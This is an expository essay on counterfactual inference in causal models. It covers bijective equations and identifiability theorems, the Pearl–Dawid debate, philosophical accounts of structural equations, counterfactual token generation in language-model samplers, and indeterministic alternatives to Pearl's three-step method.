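Any set of outcome distributions can come from an equation that rises with U, and papers sometimes adopt such an equation "without loss of generality". De Lara warns that this amounts to assuming rank preservation when the question is about individual counterfactuals, though it is harmless for questions about observation and intervention.

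Some methods for finding the direction of causal arrows assume that an equation with additive noise fits the data in the true direction. This is an assumption about observable distributions, and De Lara points out that a researcher who learns a graph this way may still choose a different equation for counterfactuals.

Fixing the functional form can still leave uncertainty about the causal graph. In *CAFE*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on artificial data sets from many random causal models, all with additive noise. The network predicts an individual's counterfactual outcome without being given the causal graph. Two graphs can fit the same data but imply different counterfactual outcomes for the same individual. For example, changing X may change Y if X causes Y, but not if Y causes X. The method averages over such graphs, weighting each by its probability.

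When only one graph fits and there is enough data, however, the range of predictions shrinks to a single value. That certainty comes from assuming the additive form, which gives models such as De Lara's reversed equation zero probability from the start. Han and colleagues' method had the lowest average error of all the methods they compared on six of seven benchmark data sets. The noise in all seven was additive, so these results show how well the method works when its assumption is true.

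### Invertible equations and uniqueness theorems

If, for a given treatment, each value of the outcome corresponds to exactly one value of U, abduction leaves no uncertainty about U. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, call such equations bijective. Examples include additive noise, the location-scale form, Y = l(X) + s(X) × U with s(X) positive, and the post-nonlinear form, Y = h(g(X) + U) with h invertible.

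Bijective equations suit continuous outcomes better than yes-or-no ones. With a yes-or-no outcome, U could have only two values, and the equation would have to be Y = U or Y = 1 − U under each treatment. The two recovery rates in a randomised trial would therefore have to be equal or add up to 100%. No bijective equation can fit Alice's trial, where the rates were 70% and 40%.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove three theorems about when data determine the counterfactuals. The simplest requires that U be independent of X and that the outcome either rise with U under every treatment or fall with U under every treatment. For each individual, all equations that meet these conditions and fit the data give the same counterfactual outcome, which is the one rank preservation gives. This is because if 30% of people have a U below some value, those same people have the lowest 30% of outcomes under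 every treatment (or the highest 30%, if the outcome falls with U).

A second theorem covers cases in which a hidden factor affects both X and the outcome. It requires an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through X and is independent of U. The outcome must still either always rise or always fall as U increases.

The third theorem drops the requirement that U work in a single direction. It uses measured variables Z that account for all the dependence between X and U and strongly influence U. Suppose a frailty score affects health only through U. If frail patients do worse than average at both dose 4 and dose 6, U works in the same direction at both doses. If they do worse at dose 4 but better at dose 6, the direction has reversed. Measuring frailty can therefore rule out some equations that a plain dose trial cannot. But this works only if frailty affects health only through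 U and the equation is bijective, a requirement that excludes the Gaussian process model.

The assumption that an outcome rises with U is sometimes easy to defend. In one of their experiments, X is the bitrate a video service chooses, the outcome is the download speed it achieves, and U is the capacity of the slowest link in the network. More capacity means a faster download at any bitrate. The researchers simulated the downloads, so they knew the true counterfactual speeds. When the bitrates in the training data were random, their method had about 4% of the squared error of a standard simulator that assumes bitrate does not affect speed.

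They also prove that two bijective equations give the same counterfactuals exactly when the same relabelling turns U in the first into U in the second for every X. For example, measuring severity from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 leaves the counterfactuals unchanged. De Lara's reversed equation switches the sign of U only for doses above 5, so the relabelling depends on the dose and the counterfactuals change.

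Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, extend this idea to whole models. Two models are exogenously isomorphic if each background factor can be relabelled separately, in the same way in every situation, so that the models' equations and probabilities match. Such models agree on every counterfactual question about the modelled variables. Chen and Du consider a class of models with a known causal order and independent background factors, in which each variable moves in a fixed direction with its own background factor. They show that models in this class with the same observational data are exogenously isomorphic, so the data are enough to answer every question on the third rung.

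In some physical systems, the same disturbance can have opposite effects in different settings. A slight misplacement of a robot's hand, for example, may push a door open from one angle and shut from another. In *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, Tan, Chen and Du (2026) therefore look for a wider class of equations that allows such reversals. They first show that invertibility is not enough to identify counterfactuals. Let X and U be independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, and compare Y = U with Y = sign(X) × U. Both equations produce the same distribution of data. But if we observe X = 1 and Y = 2, the first implies that Y would still have been 2 had X been −1, while the second implies that it would have been −2.

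To exclude such disagreements, they require that the relabelling between a model and any rival that fits the same data not depend on the situation. They prove that this requirement is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism. The condition therefore nearly restates the conclusion that the answer is unique among models that give the same answer. It also has to limit which models count as rivals, because Y = U and Y = sign(X) × U each rule out the other if both are allowed.

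Tan and colleagues tested a neural network built on this theory, using artificial data in which the direction flips at a threshold. They report a squared error of 0.16, compared with about 0.73 for methods that assume a fixed direction. But in their two-equation example, no amount of observational data could show which way U works, so a correct answer there would have to come from how someone built or trained the network.

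Each of these theorems shows that the answer is unique within a class of equations. This is useful to someone who already has a reason to believe that the true equation belongs to the class. But the theorems can't provide that reason, because the reversed and random alternatives lie outside the class and fit the same data. Choosing the class with a fixed direction, for example, means assuming that ranks never change and that the outcome under one treatment completely determines the outcome under another.

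### Keeping the choice separate from the data

An ordinary structural equation mixes the part that experiments can test with the part they cannot. De Lara separates them with a canonical representation. As in the canonical models of Alice's trial, each patient's background factor is a full list of potential outcomes, here one for every dose, and the model describes how the entries are related.

De Lara then puts all outcomes on a common scale, a step called normalisation:

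1. **Fit the trial.** For each dose t, find the increasing function ψ_t that turns a standard bell curve into the distribution of outcomes at that dose. The trial data determine this function completely.
2. **Choose the coupling.** Give each patient a hidden score E_t for every dose. Each score on its own follows a standard bell curve, and the analyst chooses how a patient's scores at different doses are correlated.
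3. **Combine them.** The potential outcome at dose t is Y_t = ψ_t(E_t).

Changing the correlations in the second step cannot disturb the fit from the first. In the dose trial, ψ_t simply adds m(t) to the hidden score. If r is the correlation between a patient's scores at doses 4 and 6, the prediction for the patient who scored 5 has mean 9.75 − 2.82r and standard deviation √(1 − r²):

| Correlation r | Expected score at dose 6 | Standard deviation |
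|---|---|---|
| 1 (rank preservation) | 6.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.61 (Gaussian process model) | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 0 (independence) | 9.7 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed ranks) | 12.6 | 0 |

The method also works for Alice's trial, where ψ uses a threshold to turn a hidden score into "recovers" or "does not recover". A correlation of 1 between her two hidden scores gives 43%, the same as under monotonicity. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 50%, 0 gives 60% and −1 gives 86%. These correlations differ from those in the earlier table, which are between yes-or-no outcomes.

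The first step may require a flexible statistical model, and De Lara trains a neural network that can only produce increasing functions. The analyst has to fit this model only once, and trying another coupling then takes little computing. With ordinary structural equations, each new assumption means finding and fitting a new model.

Some combinations of correlations are impossible. A patient's rank cannot reverse between each pair of three doses, because if it reverses from the first to the second and from the first to the third, it must be the same at the second and the third. When the dose can take any value in a range, De Lara shows that the scores at all doses cannot all be independent, since such a process would not yield a well-defined outcome for a randomly chosen dose. Bell-curve correlations also exclude some couplings. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* notes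 that one correlation determines the dependence between yes-or-no outcomes, but for continuous outcomes the analyst must also choose the shape of the dependence.

Varying the correlation shows which conclusions depend on it. For the patient who scored 5, the average improvement at dose 6 ranges from 1.9 to 7.6 points, depending on r. But the probability that the patient would have scored above 5 is more than 99.9% for every value of r, so an analyst who only needs to know whether the higher dose would have helped does not have to choose a coupling. For Alice, however, the answer to whether she more likely than not owes her recovery to the drug changes when the correlation between her hidden scores passes about 0.5, and her trial contains no information about that correlation.

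## Arguments that the equations describe real mechanisms

The data from Alice's trial fit more than one equation, so an analyst who prefers one of them needs a reason beyond the data. The best reason would be that only that equation correctly describes what the drug does in patients' bodies. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what would make such a description true and how anyone could find out.

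### Equations as laws

Pearl holds that a structural equation describes a physical process. Like a law of physics, it covers every combination of inputs, including those that never occur.

Pearl's *Comment*, a 2000 reply to Philip Dawid, gives the example of Ohm's law, which states that the voltage across a resistor equals the current times the resistance. Suppose the voltage is 10 volts when the current is 2 amperes. Had the current been 3 amperes, the voltage would have been 15 volts. Nobody can pass both currents through the resistor at the same moment, but physicists would not call the 15-volt figure speculation.

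The calculation follows the same three steps as the student's exam. Abduction finds the background factor, the resistance, which is 10/2 = 5 ohms. The action step sets the current to 3 amps, and prediction gives 3 × 5 = 15 volts. People trust the result because physicists have passed many currents through the same resistor and found that the ratio of voltage to current stays the same. Those tests support the functional form and show that the resistance doesn't change from one test to the next. Alice's trial has no such repeated tests, because each patient got one treatment once. Calling her recovery equation a law explains what kind of claim it makes but provides no evidence for it.

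Experiments can also test Pearl's requirement that each mechanism be autonomous, meaning that it keeps working when someone changes the others. An equation that makes storms depend on the barometer reading may fit the weather records as well as equations that make both depend on air pressure. But it fails when someone moves the needle by hand and no storm follows.

However, autonomy doesn't distinguish the no-effect model of Pearl's 50/50 trial from the reversal model. In both, a researcher can replace the coin flip with "treat everyone" without changing the survival equation. The two survival equations are equally autonomous, but they give opposite answers about whether a treated patient who died would have survived without treatment.

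A trial can distinguish the two models if someone can find out what U is. Suppose that U = 1 means having a certain gene variant. Carriers survive with or without treatment under the no-effect model, but only with treatment under the reversal model. A trial on carriers alone would therefore show which model is right. As with the genetic marker in Alice's trial, the result gives a single answer only because the variant fully accounts for the outcome.

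### Opening the device

Stuart Armstrong's post *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* has an example in which such a factor is part of a machine. A device reads an input A, which is 0 or 1, and produces an output B that equals A 75% of the time, whichever value A has. An engineer could build it in at least two ways:

| What the device does | First device | Second device |
|---|---|---|
| Copies A | 75% of the time | 50% |
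| Reverses A | 25% | never |
| Outputs 0 whatever A is | never | 25% |
| Outputs 1 whatever A is | never | 25% |

On one run, A and B are both 0. What would B have been if A had been 1? The first device must have been copying, so B would certainly have been 1. The second device was either copying, which it does 50% of the time, or stuck at 0, which happens 25% of the time. The probability that it was copying is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, so B would have been 1 with probability 2/3.

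Armstrong notes that an engineer could also build anything in between. If the device reverses A for a fraction x of the time, where x is between 0 and 0.25, it has to copy A for a fraction 0.5 + x of the time. The answer is then (0.5 + x)/0.75, but nobody can learn x by setting A and recording B.

Someone who opens the device might find a selector that connects one of several circuits before each run. They could then find x by counting how often it picks each circuit. If the selector is still in position after a run, they can also see which circuit that run used. The probability then becomes 1 or 0, because it was 2/3 only while the circuit was unknown.

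Both answers assume that A does not influence the selector, which one can also check by opening the device. If the selector made a fresh choice whenever A changed, knowing that the device had been copying would not help predict what it would have done with a different A, and the answer would be 75% for either design.

None of this conflicts with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which is about experiments on the modelled variables. Someone who opens the device adds the selected circuit to the model as a new variable. A reader of Armstrong's post recommended adding the same variable on paper, arguing that the two descriptions of B are identical until the hidden choice of circuit becomes a variable.

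One equation is true of the device because of its selector, but other systems may have no such part. If a single wire passed on the signal correctly 75% of the time for no further reason, there would be no underlying mechanism to find.

For a drug, the nearest thing to opening the device is learning how it acts in the body. Suppose 12% of the patients in Alice's trial have an enzyme variant that turns the drug into a poison, and they would all recover without the drug but not with it. Suppose the drug doesn't prevent anyone else from recovering. The harm rate is then 12%, so 28% of patients recover either way, and Alice's chance of recovering without the drug is 0.28/0.7 = 40%. A trial on carriers could confirm what happens to them, but the claim that the drug harms nobody else has to come from pharmacology and is only as reliable as the pharmacology behind it.

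### Testing the same unit again

Researchers cannot directly inspect the mechanisms in most patients. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, argued that the difficulty is one of principle, because nobody can ever observe a counterfactual outcome. Nobody can therefore check the assumptions modellers make about such outcomes, even though the conclusions may depend on them.

This is too strong as a general statement. Pearl had a counterexample, since comparing a trial with a survey can refute monotonicity. The survey imagined for Alice's drug refuted it by implying that the drug prevents recovery in at least 15% of patients. But refuting one assumption usually leaves many others unrefuted.

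Pearl also argued against Dawid that a false assumption does no harm if the conclusion resting on it has no practical consequences, and that any practical consequences can serve as a test. The second claim is doubtful, because some practical consequences provide no evidence about whether the conclusion is true. When a court awards damages to a patient's family, for example, nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the patient would have lived without the drug.

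Pearl's better argument uses Dawid's own example of a person who took an aspirin and whose headache went away. Pearl reads the claim that the headache went away because of the aspirin as a prediction about the person's next headache, and calls counterfactual claims "conversational shorthand for scientific predictions". Researchers can test such predictions by following the same people through several headaches.

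Suppose that, as in Alice's trial, 70% of headaches go away with aspirin and 40% without it. Researchers select people whose headache went away with aspirin and ask them not to take it for their next headache. The table gives the share who should then recover.

| | No harm | Unrelated outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's background factor stays the same | 57% | 40% | 14% |
| Each headache brings a new background factor | 40% | 40% | 40% |

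If the background factor persists, the study can distinguish three models that no ordinary trial could. Pearl suggested the weaker test of checking whether people whom aspirin once helped benefit more than average later on. Anyone who benefits from aspirin belongs to this group, so the group benefits more than average in all three models, and only the size of its benefit distinguishes them.

As in the 50/50 trial, the argument depends on people's background factors persisting, which Pearl describes as testable in principle. One test is to give the selected people aspirin for another headache. If their background factors are unchanged, all of them will recover again, and if the factors are drawn anew for each headache, 70% will. A result of 85% would mean that some relevant factors, such as sleep or stress, change between headaches. Repeating the treatment can't show how those changing factors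 would have combined with the other treatment, because each set of them occurs only once.

A first dose may also alter the response to a second. Crossover trials address this, as far as possible, by giving each patient both treatments in random order with a gap between them. They suit stable, recurring conditions like migraine. They don't work when the outcome is death, as in the lawsuit over Mr. A, or for one-time events such as a particular bank failure. Testing similar patients doesn't solve the problem, because they match the dead patient only on what doctors measured, and the counterfactual depends on unmeasured factors. Even Alice would have to fall ill again in the same way for a second test, which couldn't happen if the first illness left her immune.

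### Useful terms and true equations

Dawid proposed that models no observation can distinguish should lead to the same conclusions. Pearl was willing to accept this rule as a restriction on questions, requiring that the available data can identify the answer, but not as a restriction on the models people may write down. On this reading, the two agree about Alice more than the tone of their exchange suggests, since by either standard her trial alone doesn't settle the answer.

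Pearl and Dawid disagreed about whether science should keep a vocabulary for asking such questions. Pearl compared Dawid's position to banning negative numbers because nobody can observe a negative quantity on its own. He also drew a comparison with ancient astronomy. The Babylonians predicted the sky more accurately than the Greeks, but the Greek Eratosthenes measured the size of the Earth, which Pearl credits to the Greeks' habit of speculating about mechanisms.

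Pearl also pointed out that researchers can calculate limits on a drug's average effect in trials where some patients ignore their assigned treatment, a result Dawid accepted. The probabilities that reach those limits describe patients with fixed response types. Dawid regarded such types as metaphysical, but mathematicians also use imaginary numbers to prove theorems about real numbers.

This is a good defence of response types as a tool but a poor argument that any particular set of equations is true, since a tool can give correct results about averages whichever coupling it assumes. Four years later, in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid looked for a way to judge probabilistic theories using only what actually happens. He started from Émile Borel's principle that events of extremely small probability do not happen, so a theory fails if it gives such a probability to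 something that then occurs. For any possible set of trial records, the three models of Alice's trial all give the same probability, so they all pass or all fail this test.

### What an equation says

Before asking whether an equation is true, one has to know what its truth would consist in. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward hold that a system of equations summarises a large family of counterfactuals. Take a bathroom scale that displays pounds. Its equation is

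Reading = 0.2248 × Force, rounded up

with the force in newtons. On the summary view, this is true if, for every force, the scale would have shown the corresponding number had someone pressed on it with that force.

This view may be circular, because it uses counterfactuals to explain what makes structural causal models true, when the models were supposed to explain what makes counterfactuals true. The problem becomes practical when an analyst says that Alice would have recovered without the drug because her severity was 0.3 and, under the equation, untreated patients with severity below 0.4 recover. If the equation is only a summary, it already includes the statement that a patient like Alice would have recovered without the drug, so citing it only restates the analyst's claim.

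Woodward accepts that his account explains causal claims using other causal claims. He argues that this is not viciously circular, because one can say what counts as an intervention on X without first deciding whether X affects the outcome. That seems right as a defence of the definition. It also means that the evidence must come from outside the summary, as it does for Ohm's law, where physicists have checked many of the entries and have grounds for inferring the rest.

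J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, objects that no finite list of counterfactuals is enough. In Gallow's example, a rifleman fires if the captain gives the order, and a deserter dies if the rifleman fires. In fact, the captain gives no order. The summary view requires that the deserter would have died had the captain given the order, but not that the death would then still have depended on the shot. Pearl's method assumes this dependence when it replaces the captain's equation and keeps the deserter's. Adding counterfactuals about the imagined situation solves the problem for one intervention but not for two, and further interventions can be added indefinitely.

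Gallow therefore starts from a set of possible worlds. An equation is true if

- it holds in every world of the set,
- the actual world belongs to the set, and
- supposing a change in any variable other than the effect never leads outside the set.

Within the set, the values of the causes determine the value of the effect, a relation Gallow calls structural determination. An equation that meets these conditions stays true however often someone intervenes on the other variables. The definition also separates interventions from other changes. Resetting the scale's display to zero is an intervention on the reading, since it overrides the equation without changing the force. Taking one foot off the scale changes the reading through the equation. Leaving a five-pound weight on the scale while the person steps off changes the equation itself by adding 5.

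The account works well for the coin bet that troubled Lewis. The equation for winnings holds whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it is true whichever of these worlds are closest. Since the coin did land heads, you would have won if you had bet.

Gallow admits a case in which an equation is true but the standard way of altering it fails. A switch sends steam up one of two vents, and a hinged lid covers the right-hand vent. With the switch to the left, the steam goes right and the lid is hot. Someone can cool the lid without touching the switch by swinging the lid over to the other vent. The lid's temperature still depends on the switch, but the other way round. The action step replaces the lid's equation with "cold", which wrongly implies that the lid would stay cold if the switch moved.

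Structural determination avoids the circle only if it is given a rule for which worlds to consider under each supposition. Gallow takes the rule from whichever theory of counterfactuals the reader prefers. Without one, the account would be empty, because almost any equation holds throughout some set of worlds. For example, a person's height would determine the Earth's diameter if the set contained only worlds in which one is a fixed multiple of the other. Gallow explains what it would be for Alice's equation to be true, but not how to find out whether it is. That would require knowing whether she recovers in the relevant worlds where she goes untreated, which was the original question.

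Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, defines causality without counterfactuals or interventions. On this account, causes determine an effect when one function links them in every world that the model allows. The definition isn't circular, but Miao notes that different models can allow exactly the same worlds. For example, B = A + 1 with A as the cause permits the same pairs of values as A = B − 1 with B as the cause, so the modeller has to supply the direction by drawing the arrows. A forum post, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, also puts laws before counterfactuals. It treats the laws as real and counterfactuals as altered copies of a system, which people invent to ask questions about it. This order of explanation seems natural for machines, but it leaves open which laws govern Alice.

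Ned Hall raised a different kind of problem in 2007. Suppose two stones hit a window together, and either alone would have broken it. Now suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a drink that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The window breaks if the first stone or the second hits it, and the drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison. Both equations have the form "Y = A or B", and A and B are true in both cases. Yet many people would call each stone a cause of the breakage, while hardly anyone would say the antidote caused the survival.

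Hall concluded that equations leave out the distinction between a system's default state and departures from it. An unpoisoned drink is in its default state, and a stone in flight is a departure. The omission matters to anyone who uses a model to identify causes, but it does not make the equations false or change their counterfactuals, since removing either stone or removing the antidote would have made no difference.

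### When the random numbers are on record

People disagree about which equations are true of language models, even though these are computer programs and anyone who has a program's code can inspect its whole mechanism.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network gives every possible token a probability, and a separate routine, the sampler, draws one. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) ask what a model that wrote that its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea", would have written next if it had written purple instead. Changing the word and running the model again might produce any continuation, such as a question to the user. In their example, holding the sampler's random state fixed gives the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the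 original.

The answer depends on how the sampler works, even when the probabilities don't. Suppose a model answers a question about colours with a single token, and has these probabilities under two wordings of the question:

| | Blue | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording actually used | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Other wording | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The model answered blue. A common kind of sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes down the list of tokens until their probabilities add up to more than that number. If the list runs blue, green, purple, the number must have been below 0.5. Under the other wording, a number below 0.4 gives blue again and one between 0.4 and 0.5 gives green, so the answer would have been blue with 80% probability and green with 20%. A sampler that uses the Gumbel-max rule would have given blue about 70% of the time, purple about 30% and green never. Both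 samplers reproduce all six probabilities in the table.

These percentages apply to someone who knows only the output. Chatzi and colleagues have the program save the state of its random number generator at each step, so it can reproduce the draws exactly. With the background factor known, the counterfactual has a single answer. For example, if the first sampler drew 0.45, the other wording would have produced green. A program is thus one of the few systems in which a person can restore the same unit and observe it under both treatments.

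Even so, someone has to decide which random draws count as the same after an edit. Chatzi and colleagues point out that reusing the random seed is not enough when the edited input has a different number of tokens. Their method ties each saved state to a position in the text, so if an edit makes a sentence one word longer, every later word is generated with the random numbers first used for the word after it.

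Other researchers work without a record of the random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers them from a finished text and reuses them to generate the counterfactual version. This is abduction in Pearl's sense, and it assumes the Gumbel-max form. If a different sampler produced the text, that sampler never used the inferred numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing, changing the target score in the prompt and reusing the noise so that the new text stays close to a reference. For that purpose, the new text has to be a useful comparison, and it hardly matters whether the student would really have written it.

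Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the random numbers don't belong in the causal model at all. They are an implementation detail, and the model proper consists of its probabilities. To learn what it would have answered to another prompt, one simply gives it the other prompt. The actual answer has no bearing on the result. In the colour example, the probabilities are just those of the other wording:

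| How the counterfactual answer is computed | Blue | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler that goes down the list | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Gumbel-max sampler | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Beckers: a fresh run | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Beckers: a fresh run, stable answers only | 44% | 0% | 56% |

The last row applies if you want the counterfactual answer to stay close to the actual one. Beckers imposes counterfactual stability directly, by ruling out green, because the new wording disfavours it more than blue, and rescaling the probabilities of the other two. This requires no assumption about the sampler.

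Beckers's main argument against counting the random numbers uses a sampler seeded from the clock. Someone runs the model on a Tuesday and asks what it would most likely have answered to a different prompt. Adding "and if it had been Wednesday" can change the answer entirely, although nobody thinks the day is relevant to the question. Beckers also finds the replay method inconsistent. It replaces the model's sampler with a more convenient one and treats the result as the same model, which suggests that the sampler is not part of the model, but it then makes the counterfactuals depend on the sampler.

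That criticism is fair for claims about a language model in general, but weaker for claims about a single run. An engineer who wants to know whether a particular faulty output would have appeared under a corrected prompt can restore the recorded state and rerun the model with that prompt. A fresh run would not show what would have happened in the original one. Users of a commercial model whose sampler is hidden can only use fresh runs.

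So someone who knows all the code knows what each sampler does, but still has to decide whether the sampler is part of the question. The same issue arises with patients, though it is less clear-cut. If the hour at which Alice took her first dose affected her recovery, someone has to decide whether the imagined Alice, who takes no dose, keeps whatever else was peculiar to that hour.

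## Counterfactuals when no deterministic equation is credible

Structural equations are deterministic, so a figure like 57% for Alice describes only our ignorance of her background factors. But illness may not be deterministic. If her recovery depended partly on chance events in her body after she took the drug, then nothing about her beforehand determined how she would respond, and no structural equation for her recovery exists.

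### Why Pearl's method needs determinism

Pearl puts all the randomness in the background factors because the three-step procedure requires it. If the equation for Y were partly random, even knowing u completely would not determine the value of Y_x(u), and Pearl calculates every counterfactual probability from such values.

Pearl calls this picture Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who held that complete knowledge of the present would be enough to calculate the future. Beckers notes that Pearl gives as one reason for preferring it that counterfactuals have no definition outside it. Pearl also assumes that a modeller can always adopt it, because functions with random inputs can reproduce any table of probabilities. In Pearl's work with Tian, those inputs stand for real details that nobody recorded, such as a person's physiology, medical history and mental attitude, and the time and manner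 of the treatment.

Dawid, who objected that nobody can test assumptions about counterfactuals, also called this picture fatalistic. If Alice has a response type, what would happen to her with the drug and what would happen without it were both settled before she took anything. In 2012 Dawid and the statistician Vanessa Didelez wrote that determinism of this kind is "out of favour as a general scientific or philosophical principle", and found it an odd foundation for a theory of causality.

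Dawid instead treats causal inference as choosing between actions. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know the probability of the outcome under each option, here 70% and 40%. The doctor doesn't need to know how a patient's two potential outcomes are related, and the patient's response can remain undetermined even after treatment begins. Dawid (2014) considers this simpler than approaches that add potential responses or deterministic functions. This approach can't answer Alice's question, but Dawid doesn't consider that a loss.

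Pearl replied in 2000 that response types need not be mysterious, because each one is a group of real background settings that lead to the same pattern of outcomes. This is a good reply if some set of real details fully determines the outcomes, but Dawid doubts that any does.

Pearl has also written that the value of such a variable may stand for either a unit's identity, such as a person's name, or the characteristics that matter to the outcome. Beckers, like Dawid and Didelez, objects that these are very different. A name can always serve as the background factor, because we can attach any response pattern to the label "Alice". But doing so does not explain what in Alice would produce that pattern.

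The argument continues. Mueller and Pearl proposed using response types to choose treatments for individuals, and in 2023 Dawid and Senn called this approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*.

### Letting chance into the mechanism

Pearl's *Causality* has a short passage on intrinsic chance. The modeller keeps a probability table for each variable and follows the same three steps, except that abduction updates only the root variables, which have no causes in the model. In Alice's trial the only root variable is the treatment, which we already know. Learning that she recovered therefore doesn't change her estimated chance of recovering without the drug, which is the ordinary untreated rate of 40%.

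Pearl warns against using this method on ordinary populations, because it assumes that every unit has the same probabilities as the population. That may be adequate for quantum phenomena, where a unit is a particular experimental set-up, but people differ. If sturdy patients recover more often than frail ones whatever they take, Alice's recovery is evidence that she is sturdy, and we can't use that evidence with a table that averages over both kinds of patient.

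The procedure also has a flaw, which Beckers had pointed out and which Galhotra and Halpern (2024) illustrate with a small model in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*. In effect, a switch is certain to be on, and when it is on, a coin lands heads half the time. Suppose we see heads and ask how likely it is that the coin landed heads, without imagining any change. The answer should be 1, but the procedure returns 1/2, because abduction updates only the switch, which was already certain to be on, and prediction then flips the coin again. The same mistake would give Alice only a 70% chance of recovering on the drug, even though she took it and recovered.

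Gong (2023), in *Answering Layer 3 queries with DiscoSCMs*, deliberately accepts answers of this kind. Gong imagines a person of average ability who gets an exceptionally high test score through luck, and asks whether the score would be exceptional or average if that person retook the test under identical conditions. The consistency assumption requires an exceptional score. Gong prefers the average one, because luck need not recur, and treats the observed score as one draw from a distribution. Gong concedes that the question has no definitive answer, since the answer depends on whether "identical conditions" include the luck.

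If we treat the coin flip in the $10,000 bet as luck, the player who called heads and lost would have had only an even chance of winning with tails. That is a reasonable answer about a new flip, but people who ask about the bet usually mean the flip that took place.

### Real variables and complete causes

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers tries to hold fixed what happened and treat the rest as probabilistic. The proposal applies only to models that meet two conditions.

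The variables have to be realistic. Each one, including background factors, must represent a property of the world that we understand and know to exist, even if nobody can observe it. Any value of one variable must also make sense in combination with any value of another. The severity of an illness qualifies if doctors can say what it consists of, but "recovers only if treated" does not if it is merely a label for whatever makes an equation fit.

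The model also has to be causally complete, meaning that its background factors screen off each modelled variable from all of that variable's other causes. Once we knew Alice's treatment and the factors in the model, learning about any further cause would not change her probability of recovery. This is stricter than the usual requirement that a model include the common causes of its variables, because it also covers factors that affect only recovery.

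Pearl would expect a complete list of real causes to leave no randomness. Beckers constructs a counterexample, which we can illustrate with a deterministic system made up of a dial and a lamp. The dial has three positions, and the lamp glows red at position 1, green at 2 and blue at 3. Suppose that nothing in the world is more fine-grained than these positions, so the dial can be at position 1 in only one way.

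Let Z = 1 if the dial is at position 1 and Z = 0 if it is anywhere else. Z is as real as the dial, but when Z = 0 the lamp may be green or blue, each with some probability. To make this coarser model deterministic, we would need another variable, W, that determines whether the lamp is green or blue. Every combination of values has to make sense, so W must be able to take both of its values when Z = 1 too. But then the dial could be at position 1 in two different ways, and we assumed that there is only one, so no realistic W can make the model deterministic.

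Beckers objects to the obvious remedy of going back to the three positions, on the grounds that modellers have no criterion for the right level of description that doesn't already assume determinism, and that many useful concepts have no precise fine-grained counterpart. Nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states count as inflation, a civil war or being grateful, so these concepts have no fixed translation into the equations of physics. Even with the dial, "if it had not been at position 1" doesn't specify position 2 or 3, just as "had the dose not been 4" doesn't specify another dose.

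### Independent outcomes

Beckers gives each variable one potential outcome for every setting of all its causes, and makes these outcomes independent of one another. Suppose that treatment is the only cause of recovery in Alice's trial, and that the rest is chance. Then Y_1 = 1 with probability 0.7 and Y_0 = 1 with probability 0.4, independently. We learn from her recovery that Y_1 = 1, but we learn nothing about Y_0. Her probability of necessity is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.60, the same as in the "unrelated outcomes" model.

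The 60% now has a different meaning, though. In the earlier model, it reflected our uncertainty about a second background factor that settled whether Alice would have recovered untreated. Under Beckers's reading there is no such factor, and the 60% is the chance she would have had of not recovering.

An earlier version by Beckers gets the same result without potential outcomes. It changes only the row of the probability table that applied in the actual case, giving what actually happened a probability of 100%. For Alice, the row for treated patients goes from 70% to 100% and the row for untreated patients stays at 40%. Unlike Pearl's procedure, this one gives the right answer when asked about the drug that Alice did take. A variable also keeps its actual value if all its causes stay the same, so the coin in the $10,000 bet still lands tails.

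The 60% depends on completeness. If some background factor u also affects recovery, we first have to update our beliefs about u from what happened to Alice:

PN = 1 − Σ_u P(u | X = 1, Y = 1) × P(Y = 1 | X = 0, u)

The table shows what this does in three populations, all with the trial's overall recovery rates of 40% and 70%. In the second and third rows, the two groups are the same size.

| Population | Recovery in the first group, untreated and treated | Recovery in the second group, untreated and treated | Alice's probability of necessity |
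|---|---|---|---|
| All patients alike | 40%, 70% | no second group | 60% |
| Sturdy and frail patients | 70%, 90% | 10%, 50% | 51% |
| Drug suits one group and not the other | 10%, 100% | 70%, 40% | 73% |

In the second row, 45 of every 70 treated patients who recover are sturdy. Alice's chance of recovering without treatment is therefore (45/70) × 0.7 + (25/70) × 0.1, or about 49%. An analyst who didn't know about the two groups would report 60% and couldn't detect the error from the trial data.

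Galhotra and Halpern give an equivalent account using causal Bayesian networks. They treat each row of a variable's probability table as a separate random event and assume that all these events are independent. The probability that a patient in Alice's trial takes the drug, recovers, and would not have recovered without it is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21. Dividing by 0.35, the proportion of all patients who take the drug and recover, gives 0.60 again. Every such answer is a sum of products of table entries, so observational data are enough to compute it if the tables include all the relevant causes. Without the independence assumption, Galhotra and Halpern get a range of answers, as Tian and Pearl did.

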